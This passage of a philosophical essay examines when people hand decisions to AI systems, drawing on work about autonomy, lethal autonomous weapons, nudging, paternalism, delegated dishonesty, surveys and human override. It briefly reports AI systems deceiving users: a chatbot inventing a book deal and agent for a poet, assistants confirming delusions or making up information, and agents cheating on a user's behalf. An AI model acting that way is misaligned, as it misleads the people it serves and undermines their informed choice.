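The argument about parity is the stronger of the two, because more data can't help when the options are on a par. People do learn something from other parents, as several philosophers whom Villiger cites have argued, and if a program were usually right about who would be glad to have had children, many would sensibly listen to it. Both arguments remove one reason to delegate, that the machine would choose better, but neither shows that delegating is wrong. A student who lets a program pick between medicine and philosophy doesn't end up with the worse career, but she loses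 the chance to decide for herself what kind of person to be. Whether that loss is serious depends on how valuable it is to make such decisions oneself.

### Things worth doing oneself

Some activities should clearly stay with people. In *Computers in control* (1999), Kuflik gives the examples of solving the daily crossword and choosing a present for a friend. A program that fills in the crossword in a second leaves the solver with nothing to do. A program may also find a scarf that the friend likes as much as anything the giver would have picked, but then the giver hasn't spent time thinking about what she would like. Kuflik concludes that it can matter how a result comes about and who brings it about. People need to use their own faculties and connect with others to live with meaning, so there is some limit to how much of life anyone else can live for them.

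A better machine wouldn't weaken this argument, because the crossword solver doesn't want a more reliable way to fill the squares. But the argument does little to show which decisions people should keep. A manager who has to buy presents for 40 clients loses little by delegating, and a person who hates crosswords has no reason to do them. Kuflik's examples are best read as advice about how to use meta-autonomy. They give people a reason to keep some decisions, but people have to weigh that reason for themselves.

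The philosopher James Lenman (2001), in *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do*, considers what happens when machines provide most of what people used to provide for one another. He argues that the value of many goods depends partly on the human contribution to producing them. Pinkert's lecture notes, *Computer ethics*, quote his central claim that contributing to the meeting of human needs is itself "one of our deepest needs". Pinkert compares being unable to contribute with being the only guest who brings nothing to a dinner party, but points out that the guest may be embarrassed only because everyone else brought something. If so, no one would be embarrassed at a dinner that robots cooked for everybody.

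Lenman's worry differs from Kuflik's because no individual can deal with it by delegating more carefully. Each family on a street may have good reason to let a machine cook. Once they all do, a retired neighbour who used to feel useful by cooking for them has nobody to cook for, although she never delegated anything. This will happen more often as the machines improve. Lenman's argument supports keeping enough useful work open to those who want it, but it doesn't show that any particular decision should stay with people, and Pinkert notes that for some tasks, such as personal hygiene, people may prefer a machine's help.

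### Giving up the power to choose

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that people should be free to do as they like in matters that mainly concern themselves, but not to sell themselves into slavery. The principle of freedom, he writes, cannot require that a person should be "free not to be free". He reasons that we respect a person's choices for the sake of their liberty, and that people who sell themselves give up all future use of it, which defeats the purpose of letting them choose.

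Slavery is total and permanent, and it puts a person under the power of an owner who can use force. A traveller who lets an agent book her flights has given up control of one small area of her life, can take it back, and has no owner. Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery doesn't apply to her, but it does apply to some arrangements between these two cases.

| Arrangement | How much she gives up | Can she withdraw? | Does Mill's argument apply? |
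|---|---|---|---|
| An agent books her flights | little | yes | no |
| An agent runs her money, work and friendships | nearly everything | yes | not while she can really withdraw |
| She signs an irrevocable contract for all future bookings | little | no | to a lesser degree |
| She sells herself into slavery | everything | no | yes |

The irrevocable contract is a less clear case than the rest because she remains free in everything except travel. But Mill extends his reasoning to it, suggesting that people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from any contract that isn't about money. This is a good argument for requiring that people can override a delegation, but it gives almost no reason to limit how much they delegate. Odysseus, tied to the mast, is a mild exception, since he can't withdraw for an hour or so but then gets all his liberty back.

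Jeroen van den Hoven and other writers on computer ethics worried about "epistemic enslavement", in which a person depends so heavily on an expert system that she has little choice but to believe it. Rooksby (2009) replies that this is very common and doesn't automatically destroy anyone's intellectual or moral autonomy. That seems right, since most people depend on their dentist in the same way.

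Kuflik thinks people can reasonably defer to an expert, human or machine, but cannot reasonably give up what he calls "background-oversight" responsibility. They must be ready to review, at least periodically, whether the expert is still doing what they authorised, and to revoke its authority if it isn't. He bases this view on six senses of "responsible" and which of them can apply to a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* names him among those who stress answerability. For example, a faulty thermostat is responsible for a cold office in the sense that it caused the cold, but the staff will want an explanation from the building manager.

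A more reliable machine needs fewer reviews, but it always needs some, because people can't know it is still reliable unless someone checks. Kuflik also warns that if people lose touch with the experience and insight behind a program's design, relying on it makes their own fallibility worse. If a firm's last experienced buyer retired years ago, its staff may review its automated purchasing agent every quarter and still not notice that the prices it accepts are out of date.

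### Handing over the blame

Chiodo (2021), in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, suspects that people also delegate decisions for a bad reason, which is to use machines as scapegoats. She starts from Kant's view that others can blame and punish a being that gives itself its own law. Anyone who wants to avoid blame therefore has a motive to give up autonomy.

Her evidence comes from her own working life. Google once displayed the wrong university next to her name. She sent corrections with proof, and each time received the same refusal from an address that accepted no replies. The error disappeared only after she spoke to a person at a former publisher, whose outdated page Google's algorithm had used. She also sat on a university committee that used an automated system to assess colleagues' publications. The system handled exceptions badly, but the committee kept it.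 She thinks this was partly to save time and partly so that members could blame the system.

Two anecdotes can't show how common the motive is, and saving time may explain most of what she describes. One test would be to have every member of the committee sign the results. If they then stopped using the system, even though it took no longer than before, Chiodo would be right about them.

Avoiding responsibility is harmless when someone asks a friend to pick the restaurant, but the committee owes its colleagues a fair assessment and an explanation. It can't meet that obligation by pointing to a machine, which, as Moor says, may cause an outcome but is neither morally nor legally responsible for it. In Moor's example of how this excuse can mislead, a company announces that a computer has decided to lay off 20% of the staff. The managers made that decision, and the computer only listed the 20%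 with the least seniority.

Unlike complaints about mistakes, the objection that people use machines to avoid responsibility becomes more serious as machines improve. Following a system that is usually wrong doesn't work as an excuse for long, but following one that is nearly always right is a convincing excuse, even when somebody should have stopped it.

Better machines would therefore affect the reasons for keeping decisions in quite different ways.

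| Reason for keeping a decision with people | If machines became more accurate than any person |
|---|---|
| Machines make more mistakes | disappears |
| People should set the basic priorities | remains |
| The person affected is owed a human decision | remains, but at a higher price in errors |
| No option is best | remains |
| Doing it oneself is the point | remains, and applies more often |
| People must be able to choose again | remains |
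| Delegating would hide who is to blame | grows stronger |

Advocates of human decisions usually give too little attention to the errors those decisions can add. A right to a human judge adds no wrongful convictions when judges and programs are equally accurate, but as programs become more accurate than judges, more innocent people go to prison because of that right. A reason for keeping a decision with people can therefore hold however good the technology becomes and still be outweighed by a stronger reason for handing the decision over.

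### Lethal force

Killing is the hardest case because keeping the decision with people may do the most harm there, and because the person targeted has agreed to nothing. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, argues that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers, hit their targets more precisely, and follow the laws of war more consistently than people who are tired or frightened. If they did, he thinks it would be unethical not to use them.

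Battaglia (2026) summarises Arkin's case in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* and answers that giving machines authority over life and death is wrong however advanced they are. She argues that people are answerable for harm because others can demand their reasons, and they can offer them, accept blame or feel remorse. Following philosophers such as Stephen Darwall and Robert Brandom, she holds that moral responsibility depends on this exchange between people who recognise one another as equals. A machine can't take part in it. A machine that decides who dies treats its victims as objects of calculation, even if its aim improves.

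But a bullet can't give reasons either, and nobody concludes that rifles have authority over life and death, because the soldier who fires is responsible for the shot. Battaglia's argument therefore applies only if an autonomous weapon makes the decision itself rather than carrying out a human one.

Wood (2026) defends the use of some out-of-the-loop weapons, which nobody can guide or stop after launch. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but may confuse a tank with a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night when farmers are at home. She can also limit its range, set it to switch off after an hour, and require a match from all its sensors before it fires. Wood argues that she controls the weapon through these limits, as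 someone controls a room's temperature by setting a thermostat and leaving. On his view, if she orders the destruction of every armoured vehicle in one square of the map, she chose to destroy each vehicle the weapon hits.

Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending". A "will-offloading" system leads people to hand their judgement over to it. His example is software that recommends targets to an analyst, who makes the final choice but has come to trust the software more than himself. A human still formally decides on every strike, but Wood thinks this can be more dangerous than a weapon that runs alone within limits somebody has thought about. A traveller extends her will when she tells an agent exactly what to book, and offloads it when she approves whatever the agent suggests.

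Wood mainly rejects the idea that meaningful human control requires somebody to supervise each attack. He thinks such a requirement would also rule out missile defences that armies already use. His argument is narrow, since he assumes that commanders act in good faith, excludes weapons that go on learning after launch, and says that he isn't making a positive case for autonomous weapons.

His best examples are the easiest. A sensor can detect nearly everything that makes a tank a legitimate target, so the commander can settle the question in advance. Sensors often can't detect what makes a person a legitimate target. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding his sheep, or a soldier who is about to surrender. If the commander's instructions can't distinguish between them, the weapon has to do so after launch, and Battaglia's objection applies fully. Wood would call such a launch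 negligent and say that the commander still controlled the weapon. The commander may well be to blame, but she didn't decide that this man should die, because she knew nothing about him.

On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, which is close to Chiodo's concern about scapegoats. By including freedom, he extends the requirement for oversight from battlefields to courts and prisons. Wood's anti-tank weapon would meet this requirement if a commander can oversee it by setting its limits, but not if oversight means that somebody has to watch the attack and be able to call it off.

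Meta-autonomy requires the stricter reading, because Wood's commander can't decide again once the weapon is in the air. A short flight reduces the problem because less can change. But a tank crew can climb out with their hands up in less than a minute, and by then nobody can spare them.

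## Whether people delegate freely and for good reasons

In most delegation, someone types a request or presses a button before the machine acts, whereas the people a weapon kills never agreed to its launch. Defenders of willing delegation treat the request as an exercise of autonomy, but it protects a person's autonomy only if she knows roughly what she is handing over, nobody has forced or tricked her into it, and she has a reason she would stand by if she thought about it.

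An observer can rarely tell whether people delegate freely and for good reasons, because the agent's records look the same either way. A traveller who turns on automatic booking may have compared the agent with her own searches and decided that it does well enough. Or she may not know that it takes commissions, or may work for an employer who won't refund trips she books herself. She may also use it because it will falsely claim a student discount for her and she would rather not tell the lie herself.

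### Danaher's three conditions

Some critics think people have already lost much of this freedom. The writer Evgeny Morozov compares personalised recommendations to "invisible barbed wire", which confines people to a pleasant space they didn't choose. Danaher quotes this in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* and asks what such systems damage. Danaher takes three conditions for an autonomous choice from a book by Raz. The person must understand the rationale for her choice, have enough worthwhile options, and be free from coercion and manipulation.

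The first condition seems to rule out following a machine that nobody can explain. Danaher replies that a person may understand why she relies on an assistant even if she can't follow its reasoning. A traveller may rely on an agent because her last ten trips went smoothly, even if she doesn't know why it chose a flight through Oslo. This is a good reply, since meta-autonomy concerns the choice of who decides, not each decision that follows. However, a reason she understands can still leave out something important, such as whether the trips cost a fifth more than necessary.

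Danaher expects serious trouble only if a user's deference to a machine becomes so automatic that she no longer thinks about it. Even then, he argues, anyone who objects to this unthinking reliance should also object to unthinking habits, which already guide much of what people do. A reply, *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity*, denies that the two are equivalent. One difference is that a commuter formed her habit of taking a certain road through her own past trips, and nobody else can rewrite it overnight. But a company can change an agent with a software update while its user goes on relying on it as before.

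Danaher thinks assistants may help with options by cutting a list of thousands of films or flights to a manageable length. Some evidence suggests that people freeze when faced with that many options, though other studies don't find this. But the option that matters most for meta-autonomy is doing without the machine. Hofmann gives the example of a municipality where residents can get public benefits only through an AI scheduling system. They might understand the system well and have plenty of appointments to choose from, but they can't choose whether to use it. Prunkl is right that needing help doesn't by itself make a choice unfree, but here the municipality has removed the alternative.

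### Nudges that learn

Danaher regards manipulation as the hardest problem. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges everybody in the same way. By contrast, the legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the word "hypernudge" for software that keeps rearranging a person's choices based on what it learns about her. In a passage that Hofmann quotes, Yeung calls the technique "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent". For example, a shopping app might detect that a user accepts more offers late at night after a long day, and ask her then whether it should buy her groceries automatically from now on.

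Danaher doubts that this is a new kind of threat. He argues that nobody forms their preferences entirely on their own, and that for centuries the Church shaped the choices of ordinary Europeans more tightly than any app does. Hypernudging differs from ordinary nudging only in degree, and much of the difference is personalisation, which may serve what the user has already said she wants. He adds that when a few well-known companies control the technology, the public at least knows whom to hold responsible, as it did after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

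A difference in degree can still matter. A nudge that persuades two people in a hundred to let a machine do their shopping leaves the choice mostly to them, but one that persuades sixty does not, even if both work the same way. Danaher accepts that individuals can't deal with this alone and that regulators need to act. The comparison with the Church is also less reassuring than it seems, since few people would now call that arrangement a model of free choice.

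Danaher advises individuals to consider how many options they face and what the assistant's makers want. They are better off not using the assistant if they have few options and the company's motives are abhorrent, but have much to gain from it if they have too many options to handle and the motives are acceptable. Danaher also trusts people to judge whether a choice has made them happy, because nobody else knows better. That is true of happiness, but a guest who enjoyed her hotel can't tell from that whether the assistant hid a better one at the same price.

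### Paternalism without a parent

Some systems influence people for their own good, or are said to. Paternalism usually means limiting a person's freedom without her consent in what someone takes to be her best interest. Hofmann calls this algorithmic paternalism when an AI system does it, and argues that it can take all the traditional forms. Weak paternalism interferes with the means a person uses to reach her own goals, while strong paternalism interferes with the goals themselves, on the grounds that they are mistaken. A fitness app is weakly paternalistic if it replaces its user's exercises with more effective ones without her agreement. It is strongly paternalistic if she wants to run a marathon and it keeps steering her towards gentle walks.

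The philosopher Michael Kühler argued that health apps can do neither, because they can't tell whether a user values health for itself or as a means to something else. Hofmann disagrees, pointing to systems that already predict people's preferences in medicine, travel and entertainment. Hofmann thinks algorithmic paternalism differs from other kinds because it has no parent. A patient can ask a paternalistic doctor why he withheld a treatment, but if an opaque system restricts her, she may have nobody to ask and so no way to learn whether it did so for her benefit or its provider's.

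Under the definition, whether a restriction is paternalistic depends on consent. Blocking shopping sites on a woman's phone after eleven at night is paternalism if the manufacturer switches on the block without asking her, but not if she requested it. The idea of algorithmic paternalism therefore can't settle whether she delegated freely, because we have to know that before we can apply it. It is more useful for asking how far her consent reaches. A traveller who tells an agent to find cheap flights hasn't agreed to let it leave out the overnight ones because she needs her sleep.

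### Preferences that other people shaped

Consent may not show that a person is delegating autonomously if her circumstances have taught her what to want. According to relational accounts of autonomy, self-government depends on a person's relationships and on the institutions around her. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, discuss "adaptive preferences", which people form to fit an oppressive setting. Suppose a woman who grew up hearing that women can't handle money lets an app manage all her savings. She feels relieved and, on reflection, endorses the choice, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Nobody has deceived her about the app. On the more demanding relational accounts, she is still not fully autonomous, because she never had a fair chance to find out what she could do.

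The idea of adaptive preferences explains something that Frankfurt's and Dworkin's theories tend to leave out, but it is dangerous as a rule for individual cases because someone would have to decide which preferences are adaptive. A government or company that claimed to know could ignore whatever people said. It seems better to use the idea to judge the woman's circumstances than to overrule her. For example, a bank could offer her a course on investing and leave the app alone.

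Kempt and colleagues also think machines can help. If a person's family or partner dominates her, an assistant that gives her a moment to reflect and another point of view may improve her decisions. They warn against automating relationships themselves, though. They use a choice of health insurance to show the parts of a decision. The table shows how much one person values each outcome, and she believes she has a 20% chance of health problems.

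| | Health problems | No health problems |
|---|---|---|
| Premium insurance | 6 | 3 |
| Basic insurance | 4 | 5 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 |

Multiplying each value by its probability gives an expected value of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 for the premium plan, 4.8 for the basic plan and 8 for no insurance. If she wants the highest expected value, she should go without insurance. If she mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome, she should take the basic plan, since its lowest value is 4, against 3 for the premium plan and 0 for no insurance. If an agent working for the insurer convinces her that her chance of health problems is 60%, the expected values become 4.8, 4.4 and 4, making the premium plan's the highest.

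The agent can therefore change the result by altering one belief, or by applying a rule about risk that she wouldn't have chosen, while leaving her options and values as they are. To make an informed decision to delegate, she needs to know whose estimate of her health the agent uses and how cautious the agent is, but she doesn't have to do the arithmetic. The relational view adds that her past shaped the values in the table. She may rate insurance so poorly because everyone she knows considers it a waste of money.

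### The illusion of opting

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) applies a similar worry to decisions that shape a life, using three terms from Edna Ullmann-Margalit, Sunstein's co-author on second-order decisions. A person *opts* when she confronts a big and often irreversible choice as her own, aware of the life she is giving up. She *converts* when something coerces her into new values, and *drifts* when inertia or circumstance carries her into a future she never really faced. The terms describe only how she got there, so a person may drift into a happy life.

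The illusion of opting occurs when people seem to make such a choice but AI has weakened their ability to make it. Ji argues that this can happen even if they have many options and feel no pressure. For example, a system might rank some careers for a student, describe one as realistic, and estimate her chance of success in it at 80%. She picks that career and feels that the choice was hers. But the score may have made her future look more settled than it is, and she may never have asked what else she could want.

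Ji opens with a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months a chatbot praised his poems, promised him an advance of 100,000 yuan and a 30% royalty, and sent him to meet an agent who didn't exist. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. This is not a good example of the illusion, because the chatbot told him things that were false, and any account of informed choice can explain what was wrong with that. Ji's other example is better because nobody lies to the student in it. She takes up computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also automating the junior jobs the degree used to lead to.

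It is hard to say what would count as evidence against Ji's account. If neither having many options nor being free from pressure shows that a person has really chosen, a critic could suspect an illusion behind any decision made with AI. Parents, teachers and fashion have always made some futures look more reachable than others, too. Ji does offer a positive standard, "meta-capacity", the ability, with support from others, to form, test, revise and contest possible futures. This suggests things an observer could check, such as whether the student has talked to people who left the field or could switch courses after a year.

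Delegation can happen gradually, and few people decide all at once to let software run their affairs. A woman might let an agent handle her bookings, then her bills, then her replies to friends. Each step is small and sensible, and she exercises meta-autonomy in choosing it, but she never considers whether she wants to hand over all of these tasks together.

The people who would gain most from delegating decisions may also be the least able to check the results. Danaher cites research suggesting that being short of money or time leaves people with less attention for other decisions, and hopes that AI assistants can take over some of the burden. Ji points out that disadvantaged people have the least room to experiment and suffer most when a system misdirects them. For example, a single parent with two jobs has excellent reasons to let an agent choose her electricity contract, but little time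 to check whether it chose well.

### Keeping decisions at a cost

People can also delegate too little. In *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (2017), Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot gave participants a simple task in which they could win or lose money, and let them either choose for themselves or delegate. Participants chose for themselves too often to maximise their winnings. This pattern remained after the researchers accounted for how good participants thought they were at the task, so overconfidence didn't explain it. Participants also seemed to know that they were giving up money.

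The experiment is unusually clean evidence that participants chose freely, because they could see what each option was worth, nobody pushed them, and they paid to keep control. It is weaker evidence that they made a mistake, because they gave up efficiency for something they wanted, as did the office manager who valued each supply order at one minute of her time. The task was also artificial, and people may care less about control when keeping it means spending an hour comparing insurance policies. Still, the experiment counts against the assumption that people will delegate whatever they can, and it means that discouraging delegation can't address all of the critics' worries.

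### Delegating for the common good

It matters why people delegate, as well as whether they do so freely, and delegating can help people do what they think is right. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, had groups of six play a game that resembles the problem of climate change. Each player started with 40 units of money and could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. Players kept their remaining money if the group raised at least 120 units, and otherwise had a 90% chance of losing it. The group just reaches the target if everyone pays 2 units every round, but each player is tempted to pay less and rely on the others.

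| Who played | Number of groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Agents that participants picked from a set of five | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that participants customised | 8 | 87.5% |
| People and agents together | 16 | 68.8% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegating works as a commitment. A player who sets her agent's strategy in advance can't give in to temptation halfway through, or stop paying out of anger at someone who contributes nothing. She does better because she can't change her mind, which is a problem for a model in which every delegation should be reversible.

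Eight of the 12 human groups succeeded, compared with 13 of the 15 groups that picked agents. With so few groups, two more successes among the human groups would have nearly closed the gap. Payoffs also varied more when agents played. The experiment provides little evidence about whether people delegate freely, because the researchers decided who would delegate and participants chose only which agent to use or how to set it up. It does show something about what people want from a delegate when they have to choose one. More participants picked agents that always paid 4 or matched the generosity of others, and fewer picked agents that never paid, than a model based on human players predicted.

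In an experiment by de Melo and colleagues, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe, people behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent than when they dealt with others directly. They behaved just as fairly when the researchers only asked them to say in advance what they would do in each situation, so the effect may owe more to planning ahead than to machines.

### Delegating to avoid the blame

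Chiodo suspects that people delegate to escape responsibility, and some experiments support this, at least where the delegate is human. In a study by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, summarised by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, participants could share money with a stranger themselves or appoint someone to do it. They tended to appoint whoever gave least, so strangers received less than when participants decided directly. Bartling and Fischbacher found that more people wanted to delegate when others could punish an unfair division, because the punishment then fell on the delegate.

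In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are more dishonest when they delegate to machines. In their main task, participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the results themselves, compared with roughly 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they only set the machine a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

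The interface made most of the difference. To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to write something like "if I roll a one, report a six". With the goal setting, she moves a control towards profit and lets the machine decide what to report. The traveller who wants a student discount is in the same position if she tells her agent to "get the lowest fare, whatever it takes".

Requests for cheating also rose whether participants chose to delegate or had no choice, so making delegation voluntary won't prevent dishonest delegation. Those who chose to delegate were free to refuse, and most presumably understood what the profit setting would do, but they may have lacked a reason they would have been willing to state. Requiring people to spell out what they want would test this, because a vague instruction would no longer let them conceal their motive, but it would also remove some of the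 convenience that makes delegation worthwhile.

### What people say they would hand over

Surveys instead measure which delegations people think they would welcome. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues, which ran from April to July 2026, collected 2,601 judgements across 45 scenarios. Trust in the AI agent was the strongest predictor of how much of a task people would hand over. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 more points of automation on a scale from 0 to 4, after adjusting for other factors. Having used AI for the same task before was associated with 0.16 more points, each extra point of expected savings with 0.07 more, and each extra point of worry about a less fulfilling life with 0.08 fewer.

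People who trust an agent more tend to delegate more to it, whether or not it deserves their trust. By the estimate, a person who trusts an agent completely would hand over almost two points more than someone who doesn't trust it at all. A company could close that gap with a better product or with a friendlier voice. Previous use is just as ambiguous, since people may delegate more after learning that the agent is good, or just from habit.

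Many respondents worried about the privacy of their data, most of all in mental health and personal finance. The oddest result was that these worries didn't predict how much they would delegate once the researchers had accounted for the other factors. Respondents may have weighed the risk and accepted it, treated the loss of privacy as unavoidable, or failed to connect the two questions. Only the first would suggest an informed choice, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right. The researchers also asked people to imagine a system that could do the entire task, so respondents didn't have to judge whether it could, which is the hardest part of a real decision.

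For *You Shall Not Pass!* (July 2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues asked software developers at Microsoft, who know the technology far better, where they did and didn't want AI in their work. They sorted 1,535 answers from 448 developers into five levels, from no AI at all to full automation. In 74% of the answers, developers went no further than letting AI do work that takes effect once they approve it. In another 10% they would let AI decide unless they stopped it, and in 16% they would let it run on its own.

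Choudhuri and colleagues then looked separately at whether developers let AI do the work and whether they let it make the decisions. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI do it. As one put it, "marking my approval puts my name on it". Those who identified with a task were less likely to let AI make the decisions, while those who found it demanding were more likely to. The effects are modest. If a developer had a 26% chance of letting AI decide, identifying more with the task by a typical amount would lower that chance to about 22%, and finding the task more demanding by a typical amount would raise it to about 30%.

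People protect the work they identify with, which suggests that they delegate for reasons of their own. The effect of demanding work is harder to judge. A developer may sensibly save her effort for other things, or she may be too tired to object, like the office worker whose employer tripled her email. The researchers asked what developers want for the next one to three years, not what they do now or whether their managers would let them refuse. The sample is also selective. The team invited 8,000 developers, received 1,193 responses, and dropped 412 of them because the written answers contained too little information. The remaining developers may have thought about the question more than their colleagues.

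### What people do with an assistant

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Deferring to an assistant doesn't count as disempowerment by itself, which agrees with Prunkl's judgement about Sarah and her groceries.

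A conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude models screen and rate the conversations, and on a test set more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. The table shows how often they found severe potential. The paper gives a range for the last two kinds, and BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* puts the last at 1 in 6,000.

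| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | the assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | the user routinely leaves moral judgement to the assistant | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Actions | the user leaves many decisions and actions in different areas of life to the assistant | about 1 in 6,000 |

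Moderate cases are more common, especially in private life. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of software development conversations. In one typical pattern, users asked what to write to a romantic partner, got a finished message with instructions on when to send it, and came back for the next one. Anthropic stresses in its summary of the research that the assistant's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

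The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. They found them in users' actions in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. Many of these users had sent a message the assistant wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They had asked for the message, read it and sent it themselves, so they appeared to have delegated willingly. The true number is probably higher, since a person who regrets a message may never tell the assistant.

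The study's user ratings bear most directly on whether satisfaction shows that a delegation was a good one. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values, but this is partly because the researchers treated regret as one sign that users had done so.

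A user who believes something false has no reason to complain about it, so her approval can't show that she was well informed. But a high rating doesn't prove that the assistant manipulated her either. The researchers acknowledge that some people may like to defer, and a user who wanted help with a difficult letter may be pleased because she got it. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the raters would have rated a different answer. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell someone who asks for one script in a crisis from someone who hasn't written her own messages for a year.

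A better test would let people use an agent for a few weeks and then show half of them what it had left out, such as cheaper flights it passed over or a blunter version of a letter it wrote. Everyone would decide again whether to keep delegating. If those who saw the alternatives gave up the agent much more often than the rest, many of the original choices to delegate were poorly informed, even if people had been happy with them.

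## Whether a delegated decision can be taken back

Someone who discovers what her agent left out can decide again only if her new decision takes effect. Floridi and colleagues require that people can in principle override any delegation. An off switch is not enough for an override, because a person must also have the authority to step in, notice that something is wrong, have time to act, and have the skill to make the decision herself.

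| What an override needs | How a traveller might lack it |
|---|---|
| Authority | her employer makes staff accept whatever the agent books |
| Notice | the agent reports that it booked a hotel, but the booking failed |
| Time | she sees the mistake an hour after a non-refundable purchase |
| Skill | she hasn't planned a trip for years and can't tell whether the connections work |

Taking back a delegated decision depends on four conditions, including notice, authority and skill, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had the authority but too little notice and skill. If each condition were met 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be met only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

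### Authority and time

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes two powers that can end a delegation. Revoking an agent's mandate ends its authority to act for someone, while shutting it down stops it from running. A customer may hold the first power while the company that operates the agent holds the second. If a traveller revokes her agent's mandate at noon but the company's system doesn't register the change until midnight, the agent may keep buying tickets without authority in the meantime.

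People may also have authority that is too risky to use. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, describe NarxCare, software that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted. It counts painkillers bought for pets, so a doctor may have good reason to disagree with it. But a doctor who prescribes more than it advises risks becoming known as an overprescriber, losing her licence, and even being prosecuted. She is formally free to override the software, but most doctors in her position would probably hesitate.

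The time a person needs to step in depends partly on how closely she has been paying attention. In one study that Buijsman and colleagues cite, drivers who trusted an automated car more took longer to react. How long she has depends on how fast the machine works and whether anyone can undo what it does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by AI agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is reassuring for most delegations, but it still comes to about 8,000 actions. If an agent can identify irreversible actions beforehand, stopping for approval would give its user time where she needs it most.

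### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control requires more than a prior choice to delegate. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and her own moral responsibility for what it does.

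A traveller tells her agent to find the cheapest flights, then breaks her leg and has a new reason to avoid tight connections. If the agent keeps booking them, it no longer tracks her reasons, even though she delegated freely and could cancel at any time. Tracing, which requires someone who both understands the system and recognises their responsibility for it, can fail in a car that drives itself part of the time. The manufacturer knows the system's limits but uses its terms and conditions to make drivers responsible for accidents, while the driver knows that she is responsible but overestimates what the car can do.

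These conditions also cover people whom the decide-to-delegate model leaves out. The relevant reasons for a car include those of pedestrians and of the lawmakers who set the speed limit. A driver who overrides her car to speed past a school exercises her power to decide again, but she makes the car respond less well to other people's reasons. Conversely, Moor's very safe car with locked controls might satisfy both conditions without giving its passenger the power to override it.

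Tracking is the more ambitious standard, but it is hard to apply because someone has to decide whose reasons count and how a machine could detect them. An override is cruder, but it helps when the designers get those decisions wrong. The traveller with the broken leg can take over the booking even if nobody thought to tell the agent about injuries.

### Noticing that something is wrong

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why people struggle to take back control of automated industrial processes. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens, and operators who seldom do the task by hand lose the skill to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest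 investment in operator training.

More recent experiments have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews several from medicine. In one, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

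The system was simulated and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings, so the figures don't measure how often radiologists make such mistakes at work. The system was also wrong far more often than real products are, but a machine that is wrong in 12 cases out of 40 ought to be easier to distrust than one that is wrong once a month.

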